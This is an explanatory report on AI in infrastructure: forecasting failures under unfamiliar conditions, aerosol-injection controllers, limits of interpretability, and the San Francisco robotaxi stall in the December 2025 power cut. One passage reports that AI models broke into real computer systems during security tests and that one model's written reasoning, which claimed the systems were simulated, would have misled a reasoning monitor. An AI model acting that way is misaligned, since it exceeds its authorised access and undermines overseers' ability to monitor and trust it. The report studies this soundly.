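A hypothetical reservoir collects rain from 500 square kilometres. If 60 per cent of the rain reaches it quickly, each millimetre adds 0.3 million cubic metres of water. The reservoir has room for 30 million cubic metres, enough for the quick runoff from 100 millimetres of rain. The town downstream floods if the flow from the dam exceeds 100 cubic metres a second. The operator has three days' notice of a storm and plans to keep the gates shut while it passes.

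A learned model forecasts 120 mm of rain, close to the highest total in its training data. That much rain would bring 36 million cubic metres of water into the reservoir, so the operator releases 6 million beforehand. But 180 mm falls, bringing 54 million. The reservoir fills and the remaining 18 million goes over the spillway. If that takes 12 hours, the flow is about 417 cubic metres a second, more than four times the flood threshold. With a correct forecast, the operator could have released 24 million over the three days at 93 cubic metres a second, which is below the threshold.

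The model's track record would have given little warning. Suppose it missed each of 99 ordinary storms by 10 mm, about as often too high as too low, and the record storm by 60 mm. Its average error would be about −0.6 mm and its root-mean-square error 11.6 mm. A physical model that missed every storm by 15 mm would have a higher root-mean-square error, 15 mm. Yet if the physical model forecast 165 mm for the record storm, only 4.5 million cubic metres would spill, at about 104 cubic metres a second, barely above the threshold.

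An ensemble would let the operator weigh the cost of a larger release against the risk of a flood. If the release wastes €1 million of water and a flood costs €40 million, the release is worthwhile whenever the chance of a flood exceeds 2.5 per cent. Two of 50 members predicting a flood, or 4 per cent, would be enough. If the real storm is more severe than any member predicts and none of them shows a flood, the estimated chance is zero and the operator does not make the larger release, however costly the flood would be.

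The shortfall in this example is an assumption. Zhang and colleagues left out rainfall because ERA5's rainfall data are biased, and Wessel and colleagues tested only temperature, so neither study shows how far a learned model would underestimate record rain.

### A better analysis that made forecasts worse

Improving a model's input data can also cause distribution shift. While preparing the May 2026 upgrade of its physical system, ECMWF produced a more accurate analysis of the current atmosphere. When staff started AIFS from this analysis, the forecasts became significantly worse.

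ECMWF has not published a full explanation, but a simple case shows how this can happen. Suppose the old analysis made valleys 0.5°C too warm at night, and the model learned to subtract 0.5°C. After engineers fix the analysis, the model still subtracts 0.5°C, so its forecasts are 0.5°C too cold. Repairing the chiller's sensor in the earlier cooling example would have caused the same kind of error.

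AIFS recovered only after ECMWF retrained it on the new analyses, so ECMWF switched both systems on the same day, 12 May 2026. ECMWF caught the problem because it runs both systems and tested them together before the switch. A company that runs its own copy of an older learned model on ECMWF's data could lose accuracy in the same way without knowing that anything had changed.

### Why climate is harder than weather

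Weather forecasters make thousands of forecasts and find out within days whether each was right. A climate projection describes average conditions decades ahead, under greenhouse gas levels not found in the instrumental record. Errors in the starting state limit weather forecasts, but over decades they matter less than how the whole climate system responds to a change in the heat it receives and loses.

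*Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate* (2026) treats this response to unobserved conditions as the central difficulty for learned climate models. Weather models already have a related problem. According to *WIND* (2026), learned models that start from a warmer world tend to drift back towards the climate of their training data. A planner who used one to size a dam for 2080 might therefore design it for storms typical of 2010.

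### Controlling stratospheric aerosol injection

Stratospheric aerosol injection is a proposal to cool the Earth by releasing sulphur dioxide roughly 20 kilometres up, where it forms droplets that reflect sunlight. Nobody has done this on a scale that would measurably cool the planet, but researchers have published algorithms that would adjust the injections as the climate responds.

Kravitz, MacMartin and colleagues tested the best-known design in 2017. Once every simulated year, it compares three quantities with their targets: the global average temperature, the temperature difference between the hemispheres, and the difference between the equator and the poles. It then adjusts the injections at 30° and 15° north and south. In simplified form, the calculation for each target is

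*u* = *f* + *k*ₚ*e* + *k*ᵢΣ*e*

where *u* is the adjustment, *f* is an advance estimate of what is needed, *e* is this year's error, and Σ*e* is the sum of all errors so far. The constants *k*ₚ and *k*ᵢ set how strongly the algorithm reacts. Suppose that both equal 2 million tonnes per degree and the world is 0.3°C too warm for three years. By the third year the algorithm adds 0.6 million tonnes for the current error and 1.8 million for the accumulated one. Because the sum keeps growing until the error disappears, the method can work even if the advance estimate is wrong.

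Researchers have tested algorithm-controlled sulphur injection only in climate models. A 2018 project led by Simone Tilmes ran it 20 times in the American model CESM1 under high emissions. A 2022 project led by Jadwiga Richter ran it ten times in the successor, CESM2, with moderate emissions and a target of 1.5°C of warming. The algorithm injected most of the sulphur at 30° north and south in CESM1, but mainly at 15° south in CESM2.

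In 2023 Matthew Henry and colleagues compared CESM2 with the British model UKESM1, using the same injection strategy in both. CESM2 met its temperature targets, while UKESM1 still had considerable warming in the Arctic. Even without injections, the models disagreed about how rainfall would change over tropical land, which matters more than the global average to farmers who depend on that rain.

Feedback corrects only the errors it measures. The injections could meet all three temperature targets while one region dried out and another flooded. Adding regional rainfall as a target would not easily solve this, because four injection points cannot control rainfall in each region separately, and rainfall varies so much from year to year that confirming a real change might take decades. Researchers can average 20 simulated futures, but they would observe only one real one. Stopping the injections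 would not restore the earlier conditions, because the droplets would fall out within a year or two and the warming they had masked would return quickly.

These controllers are ordinary automation inside a simulation, not AI, and in any real deployment people would choose the targets and decide whether to inject. In 2019, Christian Schroeder de Witt and Thomas Hornigold proposed using reinforcement learning to train a controller on a learned imitation of a climate model. Such a controller could pursue many regional goals at once, but it would learn from the same climate models that disagree about regional rain. The closest real-world data come from volcanic eruptions, which inject sulphur in a single burst.

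### The expert assessment of environmental risks

AI can also affect the environment slowly through the industries that adopt it. Schön and colleagues, in their assessment for the German Informatics Society, define systemic environmental risks as harms that arise more from AI's place in economic and physical systems than from the electricity and water it uses directly.

The assessment traces these risks in three stages. First, concentrated ownership, weak regulation, market pressure and secrecy shape how companies build and use AI. Mechanisms such as rebound effects and dependence on earlier investments then amplify the harm. The damage includes depleted resources, pollution and the loss of local and Indigenous knowledge, and it falls disproportionately on marginalised communities. The assessment recommends requiring studies of these risks before large deployments and replacing companies'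 own reporting with independent checks.

Schön and colleagues reached these conclusions through a narrative literature review, choosing sources for relevance without a fixed protocol. They also interviewed six experts, two each on agriculture and biodiversity, oil and gas, and waste management. One researcher selected the literature and coded the interviews. The researchers say the interviews illustrate their framework and do not show how common the harms are. A regulator can therefore use the assessment as a list of pathways to investigate, but not to determine which of them does the most damage.

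## What looking inside a model can predict

The usual accuracy scores did not show that the FourCastNet models trained without strong cyclones would fail when one arrived. Interpretability is the set of methods for finding out how a model arrives at its outputs. One hope is that researchers could use these methods to find such a fault before a storm exposes it.

People want these methods to show why a model made a decision, what it will decide in a new situation, and what effects its decisions will have in the world. An engineer may learn that a controller opened a valve because of a high temperature reading, yet not know what the controller would do if the sensor failed, or whether the open valve will leave too little supply for the plant next door. The table shows what the main methods offer for the first two aims. None can predict effects in the world without a separate model of that world.

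| Method | Why did the model decide this? | What will it decide in a new situation? |
|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution: divide the output among the inputs | Shows which inputs mattered, compared with a chosen baseline | Misleading when inputs interact |
| Readable models: a short set of rules that runs the system or imitates its controller | Complete for the rules; approximate for a controller they imitate | Complete for the rules; uncertain for a controller they imitate |
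| Sparse autoencoders: split a network's internal numbers into features | Suggests causes that researchers can test | Little evidence that it helps |
| Reruns: change the input and run the model again | Shows which changes alter the decision | Reliable, but only for the cases tried |

### Why did the model make this decision?

Suppose a model forecasts the load on a power line as a percentage of the line's limit. It forecasts 60 per cent on a mild day, 70 in hot weather, 80 during maintenance on a neighbouring line, and 100 when hot weather and maintenance coincide. SHAP, a common attribution method, explains the forecast of 100 by introducing heat and maintenance in each possible order and averaging how much each raises the forecast. Heat adds 10 points if it comes first and 20 if it comes second, so its share is 15. Maintenance adds 20 points if it comes first and 30 if it comes second,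 so its share is 25.

The shares add up to the 40 points to be explained, but they don't show the interaction. An operator who concluded that heat is worth 15 points would expect 75 per cent on a hot day without maintenance, but the model would forecast 70. LIME, another popular method, varies the inputs at random and fits a simple formula to the outputs, so two runs can give different explanations of the same decision. *The Black Box Problem* (2025), a review of opaque AI in critical infrastructure, concludes that current explanation methods are not stable or robust enough to guarantee safety.

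Attribution does not examine the inside of the network. Each layer of a network turns its input into a list of numbers, called activations, and a single number often responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites each list as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. For example, in a layer with only two numbers, rain might raise the first, wind the second, and a cyclone both equally. A reading of (2, 2) could then mean either rain and wind or a cyclone. The autoencoder would report a cyclone, because that takes one feature instead of two. Using fewer features makes the result easier to read, but researchers still have to check whether the original network treats a cyclone as one thing.

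MacMillan and Ouellette (2025), in *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model*, made this check on GraphCast, one of the learned models that underestimated record-breaking weather. GraphCast's middle layer holds 512 numbers for each of 40,962 points on the globe, and the autoencoder represented each set using at most 32 of 4,096 features. One feature became active around tropical cyclones in all the major ocean basins. Its F1 score, which penalises both missed cyclones and false alarms, was 0.48 out of 1, compared with 0.01 for the best single number in the layer.

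That match was only a correlation, so the researchers changed the feature to see how the forecast would change. They started from Hurricane Ida in August 2021, just as it began to intensify, and ran GraphCast ten days ahead while raising or lowering the feature by 5, 10 or 50 per cent at every step. The storm strengthened when they raised the feature and weakened when they lowered it, while its path stayed roughly the same. After moderate changes, wind and pressure around the eye still balanced as physics requires, but the largest increase made the storm grow unrealistically. This is good evidence that GraphCast uses the feature to forecast a storm's strength, though it does not show whether the model can forecast a storm stronger than any in its training data.

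Other features were harder to interpret. Two followed the extent of sea ice, which GraphCast never receives as data, but the researchers did not test whether they affect its forecasts. Some followed GraphCast's computing grid and often had nothing to do with the weather. An autoencoder applied to an untrained copy of GraphCast also found daily and seasonal patterns, so a feature that follows the seasons is not by itself evidence that the model has learned anything.

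The features also change from one autoencoder to the next. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tropical Cyclone Attributes in Sparse Autoencoder Features of an AI Weather Model*, trained five autoencoders on the same layer of GraphCast and compared their features with cyclones from 2018 and 2019. The feature that best matched the cyclones' positions scored between 0.35 and 0.51, depending on the autoencoder. The broad pattern varied less. Several features matched a cyclone's position, and some of these also matched the shape of its pressure field. In the autoencoder they studied most closely, the best feature responded strongly to Hurricane Dorian near its peak but only weakly in its early days, so an alarm based on that feature would have been least reliable when people had the most time to prepare.

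*Beyond Linear Superposition* (2026) argues that the standard autoencoder can merge several physical mechanisms into one feature, and proposes a more flexible design.

### What will it decide in a new situation?

The simplest way to find out what a model will do in a situation is to run it on that situation. Looking inside the model is worth the effort when there are too many situations to try, or when nobody has thought of the one that matters.

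If a model is a short enough set of rules, a person can predict what it will do by reading them. A decision tree, for example, is a series of yes-or-no tests. A tree controlling a cooling plant might run three chillers if the outdoor temperature is above 30°C, two if it is cooler but the load exceeds 2,000 kW, and one otherwise. Anyone reading this tree can see that it will run three chillers at 45°C, even if it has never been that hot at the plant. It will also run three at that temperature when the building is empty, or when a broken sensor reads 200°C.

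Dmitruka and Freivalds (2026), in *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control*, trained such a tree to imitate a neural network. They first trained the network with PPO, one of the algorithms in the RL2Grid tests, to switch connections on a simulated grid of 14 substations. They then trained the tree on the network's choices in situations where a line was above 85 per cent of its limit. The tree has 100 endpoints, each of which selects one of 219 actions. In test cases, it selected the network's top-ranked action 78 per cent of the time and one of the network's top three 99.9 per cent of the time.

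On 100 new three-week episodes, the tree kept the grid running to the end in 59, the network in 37, and a controller that did nothing in 3. The tree was copied from the network but probably did better because the network was not fully trained and still chose partly at random, while the tree always takes the same action in the same state. The result shows that a readable controller can work well on a small grid, but not that it would beat a fully trained network.

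Shuffling the inputs showed that the network depended mainly on the loads on the lines, and the tree mainly on how the substations were connected. Reading the tree therefore explains what the tree does, but not why the network made the same choice. The tree could also go wrong if a familiar layout occurred with unfamiliar loads. In one episode that it survived, it briefly pushed a line above 120 per cent of its limit.

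Researchers hoped that sparse autoencoders would help detect problems in unfamiliar conditions when a network is too complex to copy into readable rules. The main tests of this idea used language models. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) used 113 datasets to train probes, which are simple classifiers that look for a particular property in a model's activations. Some probes used an autoencoder's features, which should in theory help them pick up the relevant concept and ignore coincidences. Adding these probes to a practitioner's options produced no consistent gain, even when the training data were scarce, unbalanced or mislabelled. In eight tests of distribution shift, some of which only changed the language of the text, the autoencoder probes often did worse than a standard probe on the raw activations.

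In the same year, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to detect harmful requests disguised in ways not found in the training data. Probes on autoencoder features again did worse than simple linear probes, and the team made basic research on autoencoders a lower priority. Sam Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, objected that such tests could not show whether an autoencoder had found the right features, because even a perfect set of features might not make a better classifier.

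*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested that more directly by building artificial activations from 3,200 known features. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real models, three of the four autoencoder designs recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the features, and the fourth, TopK, recovered 43 per cent. All four found mainly the most common features. The GraphCast studies used TopK, which may still miss the features that matter in record-breaking storms because such storms are rare.

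Korznikov and colleagues also found that autoencoders with some parts frozen at random values did almost as well as fully trained ones on standard tests with real language models. On a test of how interpretable the features were, the partly frozen autoencoders scored 0.87 and the fully trained ones scored 0.90. A good score on these tests is therefore weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the features the model uses.

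Some of the earlier failures came from how the features were labelled. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, labelled features using forum posts that users had tagged by topic, instead of descriptions written by a language model. With these labels, changing a feature steered a model towards a topic almost as well as a light form of retraining, though less well than a written instruction. Nanda, in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, describes how his team moved from trying to reverse-engineer whole models to working on tasks where it can measure progress.

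### What will follow in the world?

A component can contribute to a cascade even when we fully understand it. Each overvoltage relay in the Iberian blackout compared a voltage with a setting, so its decisions were easy to understand. An inspector who read all the settings would have found the relays that broke the rules by tripping too early. But to predict that each disconnection would raise the voltage at the next plant, the inspector would also have needed a model of the grid and of how much reactive power each plant was absorbing.

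The home chargers in the earlier example followed an even simpler rule, but a planner could not learn from reading it how many other chargers follow it. Once the planner has counted them, an opaque scheduler would add little difficulty, because the planner could run it on tomorrow's prices and multiply the result by the number of chargers.

### The argument for requiring interpretability

The case for requiring operators to use interpretable models depends on three premises: harm comes from the model's reasoning, someone can read that reasoning, and that person can act in time.

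Harm sometimes comes from the model's reasoning. FourCastNet forecast that storms stronger than any in its training data would weaken, and early models of commercial cooling plants left out the controller's actions. But in a cascade, every component may do what its designers intended, as the scheduling program did in the example of the three power lines.

Whether a person can follow a model's reasoning depends heavily on the model's size. Dmitruka and Freivalds also trained a random forest of 100 trees. Each test in it is as simple as those in the single tree, but the forest has 190,628 nodes, far too many for a person to follow. Language models seem easier to follow because many write out their reasoning, but that text can mislead. In September 2026 Anthropic published an investigation of incidents in which its models had broken into real computer systems during security tests. One of them,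 Claude Mythos 5, repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation. Anthropic at first took such statements to be the models' real beliefs, and later said it should not have.

Anthropic's investigators tested the statements by rerunning the model from chosen points in the record with altered evidence. Clearer evidence that the systems were real hardly changed what the model did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Studies of its activations weakly suggested that its written statements did not always match its internal state. Anthropic also tested a monitor that reads a model's written reasoning, which would have missed the incident because the reasoning led it to treat the systems as simulated. Monitors that directly block harmful actions reliably caught this kind of behaviour.

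The time available to act depends on the system. *Human-AI interaction in safety-critical network infrastructures* (Mussi, Metelli and colleagues, 2025) describes how grid operators use a "last time to decide", which is the deadline minus the time an action needs to take effect. If an overloaded line will disconnect in 20 minutes and rerouting its power takes 12, the operator has 8 minutes to decide, so an explanation that takes 10 minutes to check would come too late. In the Iberian blackout, operators had only seconds. These limits apply only to explanations read during an emergency. Engineers can spend weeks reading a decision tree before connecting it to any system.

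Supporters of interpretability accept that it cannot predict a cascade by itself, but argue that it can remove some of the faults that start one. For example, it can expose a model's reliance on false cues. Smith and colleagues' one positive result was that their autoencoder quickly revealed misleading coincidences in their own training data. But Kantamneni and colleagues could find similar problems with simpler methods, and the engineers who studied the cooling plants changed one setting at a time to discover that their models ignored the controller's actions.

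Looking inside a model might also show when it faces conditions unlike those in its training data. Each endpoint of a decision tree can store the range of training conditions that led to it, so the system can warn the operator when a new case falls outside that range. There is less evidence that this works for large networks. Sometimes looking inside is also unnecessary. Comparing each storm's starting pressure with the lowest in the training data would have flagged the storms that FourCastNet wrongly forecast to weaken.

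The best recent evidence is that looking inside a model can speed up investigations. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one language model to describe activations in words and another to reconstruct the activations from the description. They used the pair to investigate why an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The descriptions repeatedly included the claim that the user was really a Russian speaker, which led the researchers to faulty training data that paired translated questions with untranslated answers. The descriptions can contain false statements, so investigators need to confirm each lead by other means.

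An investigator also needs a record of what the model received and which version was running, and many utilities do not keep one. For most operators, good records would probably help an investigation more than a better view of the model's activations.

### Whether high-stakes decisions should use opaque models

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019) that explaining an opaque model is the wrong goal. She reasoned that an explanation that matched the model perfectly would be a readable model that could replace it, and that any other explanation must sometimes be wrong. Dmitruka and Freivalds' tree illustrates her point because it works well as a replacement for the network, even though it mispredicts the network's action in about a fifth of cases.

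Rudin also argued that readable models are not usually less accurate, at least when the data contain a limited number of meaningful measurements. In her main example, three short rules based on age, sex and past offences predicted whether a defendant would be arrested again about as well as COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts use.

Alex John London's *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019) argues instead that a model should be judged by careful tests of its accuracy in a specific use. Doctors have long relied on trials in the same way, to show that drugs are safe and effective even when nobody understands why they work. Maya Krishnan's *Against Interpretability* (2020) adds that people usually want interpretability as a means to another goal, such as avoiding bias, and can often test directly whether a model meets that goal.

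Seeing how a model works doesn't necessarily help people catch its errors. In experiments published in 2021, Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked people to estimate the prices of New York flats with a model's help. People who could see how a simple model worked were better at predicting its output but worse at noticing when it was badly wrong, apparently because they had too much information to take in.

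London's comparison with drugs is weakest for rare events. A trial can include thousands of typical patients, but a forecaster cannot test a model on thousands of record storms. Rudin's advice is also hard to follow in weather forecasting, because nobody has a short set of rules that forecasts the weather. The closest alternative is a physical model, whose equations are known, but the newest learned ensembles forecast heat records better. A forecaster who insisted on understanding the model would therefore give up some accuracy, whereas on Dmitruka and Freivalds' small grid the readable controller also performed better.

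## Robotaxis in the San Francisco power cut of December 2025

A person can understand a rule completely and still not know how it will affect a city. Under a simple rule used by Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, a car that reached a traffic light with no power could send a remote worker a request to confirm that it was safe to cross, and it waited for the answer. On Saturday 20 December 2025, a power cut turned off traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Hundreds of cars were following the rule that evening, and some stood in the road until a worker was free to reply.

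### From the substation fire to the suspension of service

The power cut affected nearly a third of the city. Waymo and the city both gave accounts of it to the California Public Utilities Commission, the state agency that licenses paid passenger services. According to Waymo (2026), traffic lights first went dark at noon. The city's account is in *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which the agency wrote with the fire, police and emergency departments. According to this account, dispatchers sent firefighters at 2:18 pm to the electricity substation where a fire had caused the power cut. The first crew arrived two minutes later, found a Waymo car blocking traffic and had to spend time moving it so that other crews could get in.

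Waymo's AI driving software treats a junction with dark traffic lights as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. *Autonomously navigating the real world*, a Waymo blog post from the days after the power cut, reports that the company's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday. Sometimes the software requested confirmation from a remote worker, who judged whether the car could go but did not drive it. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution early in its deployment, and they had worked in smaller power cuts.

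Waymo said its cars had no notable trouble for the first few hours. At about 3 pm, the company began calling some of them back to their depots because the power had failed at its own buildings too. At about 5 pm, the cars began sending far more requests for confirmation than usual. Workers took longer to answer, and cars waiting at dark junctions added to the congestion. Waymo gave no reason for the timing. The sun had set a few minutes before five, and darkness and Saturday evening traffic may both have contributed.

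At about 5:55 pm Waymo suspended its ride service and hurried to park its cars or return them to depots. But the city received more reports about robotaxis between 6 and 8 pm than at any other time, probably because the empty cars still had to drive through the same dark junctions to reach a kerb or depot.

Waymo did not explain whether a learned model or a written rule decided when a car should ask for help. People made the other important decisions. Engineers had required the cars to wait for an answer, remote workers gave the answers, and managers kept the service running for most of an hour after the surge began.

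### What the company and the city counted

| Figure for 20 December | Who counted | What the figure leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| More than 7,000 dark signals crossed | Company | How long the cars waited before crossing |
| 829 cars in the affected area between noon and 11 pm | Company | How many were there at the same time |
| 1,593 stops of two minutes or more | Company | Where each car stopped, for how long, and whether it blocked anyone |
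| Over 96% of those stops ended with the car driving on by itself | Company | How long the car stood there first |
| 42 reported incidents, against 6 on the previous Saturday | City | Incidents that nobody reported with a location |
| 31 calls to Waymo's hotline for emergency services, one of them 53 minutes long | City | How long cars stayed in the way after the calls |
| One ambulance delayed by 40 minutes | City | What the delay meant for the patient |

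Dispatchers had sent the ambulance at 5:14 pm, but a stalled Waymo car blocked it on the way. City staff called the hotline at 5:28 to have the car moved, and again at 5:55 to ask when Waymo's field team would arrive. At 5:32, dispatchers sent fire crews to a fire near Grant Avenue and messaged the robotaxi companies to keep their cars away. The first crew got there in four minutes, but a Waymo car blocked another crew. Twenty-one minutes after the first message, a dispatcher was still on hold with Waymo.

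Dispatchers spent two hours and 36 minutes on calls to Waymo's hotline, most of it on hold, on a day when the emergency number received about 40 per cent more calls than average. Hardly any of that increase was related to robotaxis. But dispatchers who were on hold with Waymo could not answer other calls, so the company's staff shortage caused a smaller one at the city's emergency centre.

Neither set of figures measures the total effect. Waymo's count of stops includes cars held up by ordinary congestion or by other people's driving, as the company points out, and it counts a two-minute stop the same as a forty-minute one. The 96 per cent figure doesn't account for duration either, so a car that blocked a junction for half an hour and then drove off counts as a success.

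The city's figures come from records that staff keep for other purposes. SFMTA believes they are far too low, because people busy with an emergency don't stop to report robotaxis, and its controllers heard of more blocked buses and trams than were recorded. Waymo cars obstructed public transport in seven of the 42 incidents, and one public transport vehicle was delayed by 41 minutes. If it carried 40 people, they lost 27 hours in total, but the city counts this as one incident. Some reports may have raised the count, because people who had seen pictures of stranded robotaxis may have reported cars they would have ignored a week earlier.

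The two accounts don't quite agree where they overlap. Waymo knew of two cars that emergency crews had moved by hand, while the city documented at least four such incidents. Waymo also described the hours before 5 pm as largely free of trouble, but the crew at the substation was blocked and the first hotline call came before then.

A proper estimate would compare the delay to everyone else with the delay they would have had if people had been driving those 829 cars, because dark signals cause jams even without robotaxis, and human drivers also block junctions. This would require the location and duration of every stop, and a traffic model good enough to simulate a citywide power cut. Waymo's reports to the commission include the locations and durations, but the city can't see them.

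### How a short check became a long wait

Some arithmetic about queues shows how a precaution that costs one car a few seconds can stall a fleet. Suppose that *N* cars each drive for *Z* minutes on average between requests and then wait *R* minutes for an answer. Each car makes a request every *Z* + *R* minutes, so together they make *N*/(*Z* + *R*) requests a minute. Once the queue has settled, workers handle the same number, *X*. Setting the two equal and rearranging gives

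*R* = *N*/*X* − *Z*

The figure of 829 cars in the following calculation comes from Waymo's filing. Everything else is an assumption made for illustration, including that all 829 were on the road at the same time.

If each car sends one request for help an hour on an ordinary day, and a worker takes 30 seconds to handle it, the fleet makes about 14 requests a minute, enough to occupy seven workers. A company with 70 workers on duty would seem to have ten times as many as it needs.

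Now suppose the power fails and each car asks every 5 minutes. Seventy workers who take 30 seconds per request can handle 140 requests a minute. The mean response time is 829/140 − 5, or about 0.9 minutes, more than half of which is the 30 seconds a worker spends on the request. Other drivers would barely notice. But a jammed junction in the dark is harder to judge than a clear one, so suppose each request takes two minutes instead. The same workers can then handle only 35 requests a minute, and the mean response time is 829/35 − 5, or about 19 minutes, which is twenty times as long even though each request takes only four times as much work.

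The number of stopped cars equals the response time multiplied by the number of requests handled per minute. About 130 cars are stopped when requests take 30 seconds, and about 650 when they take two minutes. The longer queue would nearly reach its full size in about 15 minutes, leaving managers little time to notice it and call in more staff.

The real backlog was milder than the calculated one. In the calculation, workers handle 35 requests a minute from 5:00 to 5:55 pm, or about 1,900 in total, nearly all after a wait of more than two minutes. Waymo logged 1,593 stops of more than two minutes over eleven hours, and not all of those were at dark signals. The calculation shows how sharply the wait rises once every worker is busy, but it is not a reconstruction of the evening.

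It also shows that if each request took two minutes to handle, the company would need nearly 240 workers to avoid a lasting queue, and most of them would be idle on any other day. The original 70 could keep up if each car sent a request only once every 25 minutes.

Waymo chose to reduce the number of requests its cars sent to workers. By the end of January it could mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars more context so that they send fewer requests at dark signals. It had also set up an internal alert for sudden rises in requests, so that managers can act sooner. The blackout marker removes some of the original precaution, because the cars now decide some cases they used to refer to a person. Whether that is a good trade depends on how often workers had corrected the cars, and Waymo gave no figure for this.

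The confirmation rule was a sound safeguard for a single car, because the wait was short and the alternative was to risk driving into cross traffic. It failed for the fleet because the cars shared a group of remote workers, and there were enough workers only if cars became unsure at different times. The power cut made many cars unsure at once. As with the home chargers in the earlier example, simulating one car at a time could not have revealed the problem.

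### Whether Waymo could have foreseen it

Waymo told the commission that the evening was a "novel challenge". It said it saw no safety or reliability issue that called for new rules in the commission's proceeding, because its cars had recognised dead signals correctly in the vast majority of cases and it had already begun to fix the rest. It also pointed to its round-the-clock team of incident managers.

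The city's transport agency, SFMTA, disagreed that the event was novel. It argued that power cuts, communications failures and earthquakes are certain to happen, whatever companies call them, and that regulators should make companies plan for them. It was more concerned with what a much larger fleet would do in a much larger emergency than with who was to blame for December. San Francisco has planned for years for another great earthquake, when stalled cars could block evacuation routes as well as fire engines.

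Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who specialises in self-driving car safety, told Reuters in the days after the power cut that regulators would be derelict if they did not now demand proof that robotaxis could handle an earthquake.

The city and Koopman have the stronger argument. Waymo had foreseen dark signals, had written a procedure for them and had used it in smaller power cuts. It apparently failed to foresee how many more requests a bigger fleet and a bigger blackout would produce. Predicting this needed no new science. There had also been a warning about staffing. On 8 June 2025, during an earlier activation of the city's emergency centre, dispatchers called Waymo's hotline five times, for 38 minutes in all, without getting an effective response. Waymo dealt with the problem after the mayor sent a text message, and he had to contact the company again on 20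 December.

Waymo's position is stronger on the details. Nobody could easily have predicted that the cars would cope from noon until late afternoon and then fall behind within the hour. The company also changed its software and procedures within six weeks, faster than any rule could have forced it to. But those changes deal with dark traffic lights. An earthquake could also bring down the mobile network. Cars then could not reach remote workers, however many were on duty, and Waymo might be unable to tell its cars about the blackout.

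### The commission's questions and the dispute over data

Two state agencies oversee robotaxis in California. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether a company may run driverless cars on public roads, and the Public Utilities Commission decides whether it may carry passengers in them. The commission had opened a review of its robotaxi rules in August 2025. On 6 January 2026 the judge in charge of that review, Robert Mason, asked how many cars had stopped in the power cut, for how long and why, how this had affected emergency services, and whether any passengers had been inside.

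At a conference three days later, Waymo claimed that its data on stoppages were confidential, but on 30 January it released the number of cars, the number of stops and the share of stops that ended without retrieval. It said the disclosure was voluntary and did not waive its confidentiality claims over the same kind of data in its quarterly reports. It did not say how long the stops lasted, and it answered the question about passengers by describing its general procedures for letting them out.

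The commission has required companies to report stoppages since a November 2024 decision. A stop counts if it lasts at least 120 seconds and the car can't proceed without outside help. Waymo objected that the data alone can't establish whether the help was necessary, and that experts would have to review each stop by hand. This is a fair point about what a raw total means, but a weak reason for withholding the details. SFMTA replied that the city and the companies should review the stops together to learn where cars tend to get stuck and whether those places are near fire stations or depots.

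The city asked the commission to reject the confidentiality claims quickly. It fears a repeat of its experience with ride-hailing companies, which have fought over the release of their data for more than a decade. It particularly wants the durations because without them it could only assume that as many as 64 cars, the remaining 4 per cent, had needed someone to fetch them.

The city also asked each company to write an emergency plan suited to the size of its fleet, consult local agencies about it, test it with them in exercises, and update it as the fleet grew. Updating the plan matters most for a problem like the December backlog, because a plan that works for 200 cars can fail for 800 even if the cars are the same.

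### What California has changed since

On 28 April 2026 the DMV adopted new rules for driverless vehicles. Insurance Journal's *California Adopts Rules Allowing Testing And Deployment of Heavy-Duty AVs* (2026) reports that the rules allow heavy driverless trucks on the state's roads and expand the safety requirements for all classes of vehicle. Companies must now answer calls from emergency officials within 30 seconds, and officials can declare emergency exclusion zones that robotaxis must leave or avoid.

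The time limit would have helped on 20 December. If Waymo had answered all 31 hotline calls within 30 seconds, dispatchers would have spent a total of at most about 16 minutes waiting for an answer. But answering a call doesn't move a car, and if a company met the limit by taking staff away from the cars' own requests, the cars would wait longer.

Exclusion zones have a similar weakness. The city had an informal version in December, but its two messages about the fire near Grant Avenue did not keep the street clear. A car waiting for permission to cross a junction can't leave a zone until someone answers its request. If the zone covers a blacked-out district, every departing car also has to cross more junctions with dark signals and may ask for help at each one. An order to leave could therefore lengthen the queue of requests it was meant to relieve, unless the company has already cut the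 number of requests, as Waymo says it has.

The commission has moved more slowly on emergencies. *Track 1A Decision* (Baker, 2026), a commissioner's proposal dated 4 September, covers exemptions from older rules for hired vehicles, the return of suspended permits, the disclosure of operating areas, airports, and vehicles built without driver's controls. It does not cover emergency plans or public access to stoppage data. The only issue it postpones from this stage of the review is whether children may ride alone. The city had asked the commission to take up disaster planning early. The commission has not yet done so, but the proceeding remains open.

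Commissioners could vote on the proposal on or after 8 October. Hale (2026) reports in *California Lets Robotaxi Services Serve Airports* that they voted 5–0 to let robotaxis serve airports and dropped the commission's own approval step. Baker's September text kept such a step for driverless services, so if this was the vote on his proposal, the commissioners amended it first. Either way, letting robotaxis serve airports does not fix the problem from the December power cut.

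The commission's rules are mainly about passengers, which is part of the difficulty. A company has to file a passenger safety plan, and Baker's proposal would have it add the risks of airport trips. In the power cut, much of the harm fell on people outside the cars, such as the patient waiting for the ambulance. This is a typical downstream effect, and even an excellent passenger safety plan can leave it out. KQED's *California Lawmakers and Drivers Pressure Regulators to Reign In Autonomous Vehicles* describes local officials and ride-hail drivers urging the commission to hand control of driverless cars to local leaders, who are responsible for the fire engines and buses that the cars delay. But a company might then face different rules in each city along a single trip.

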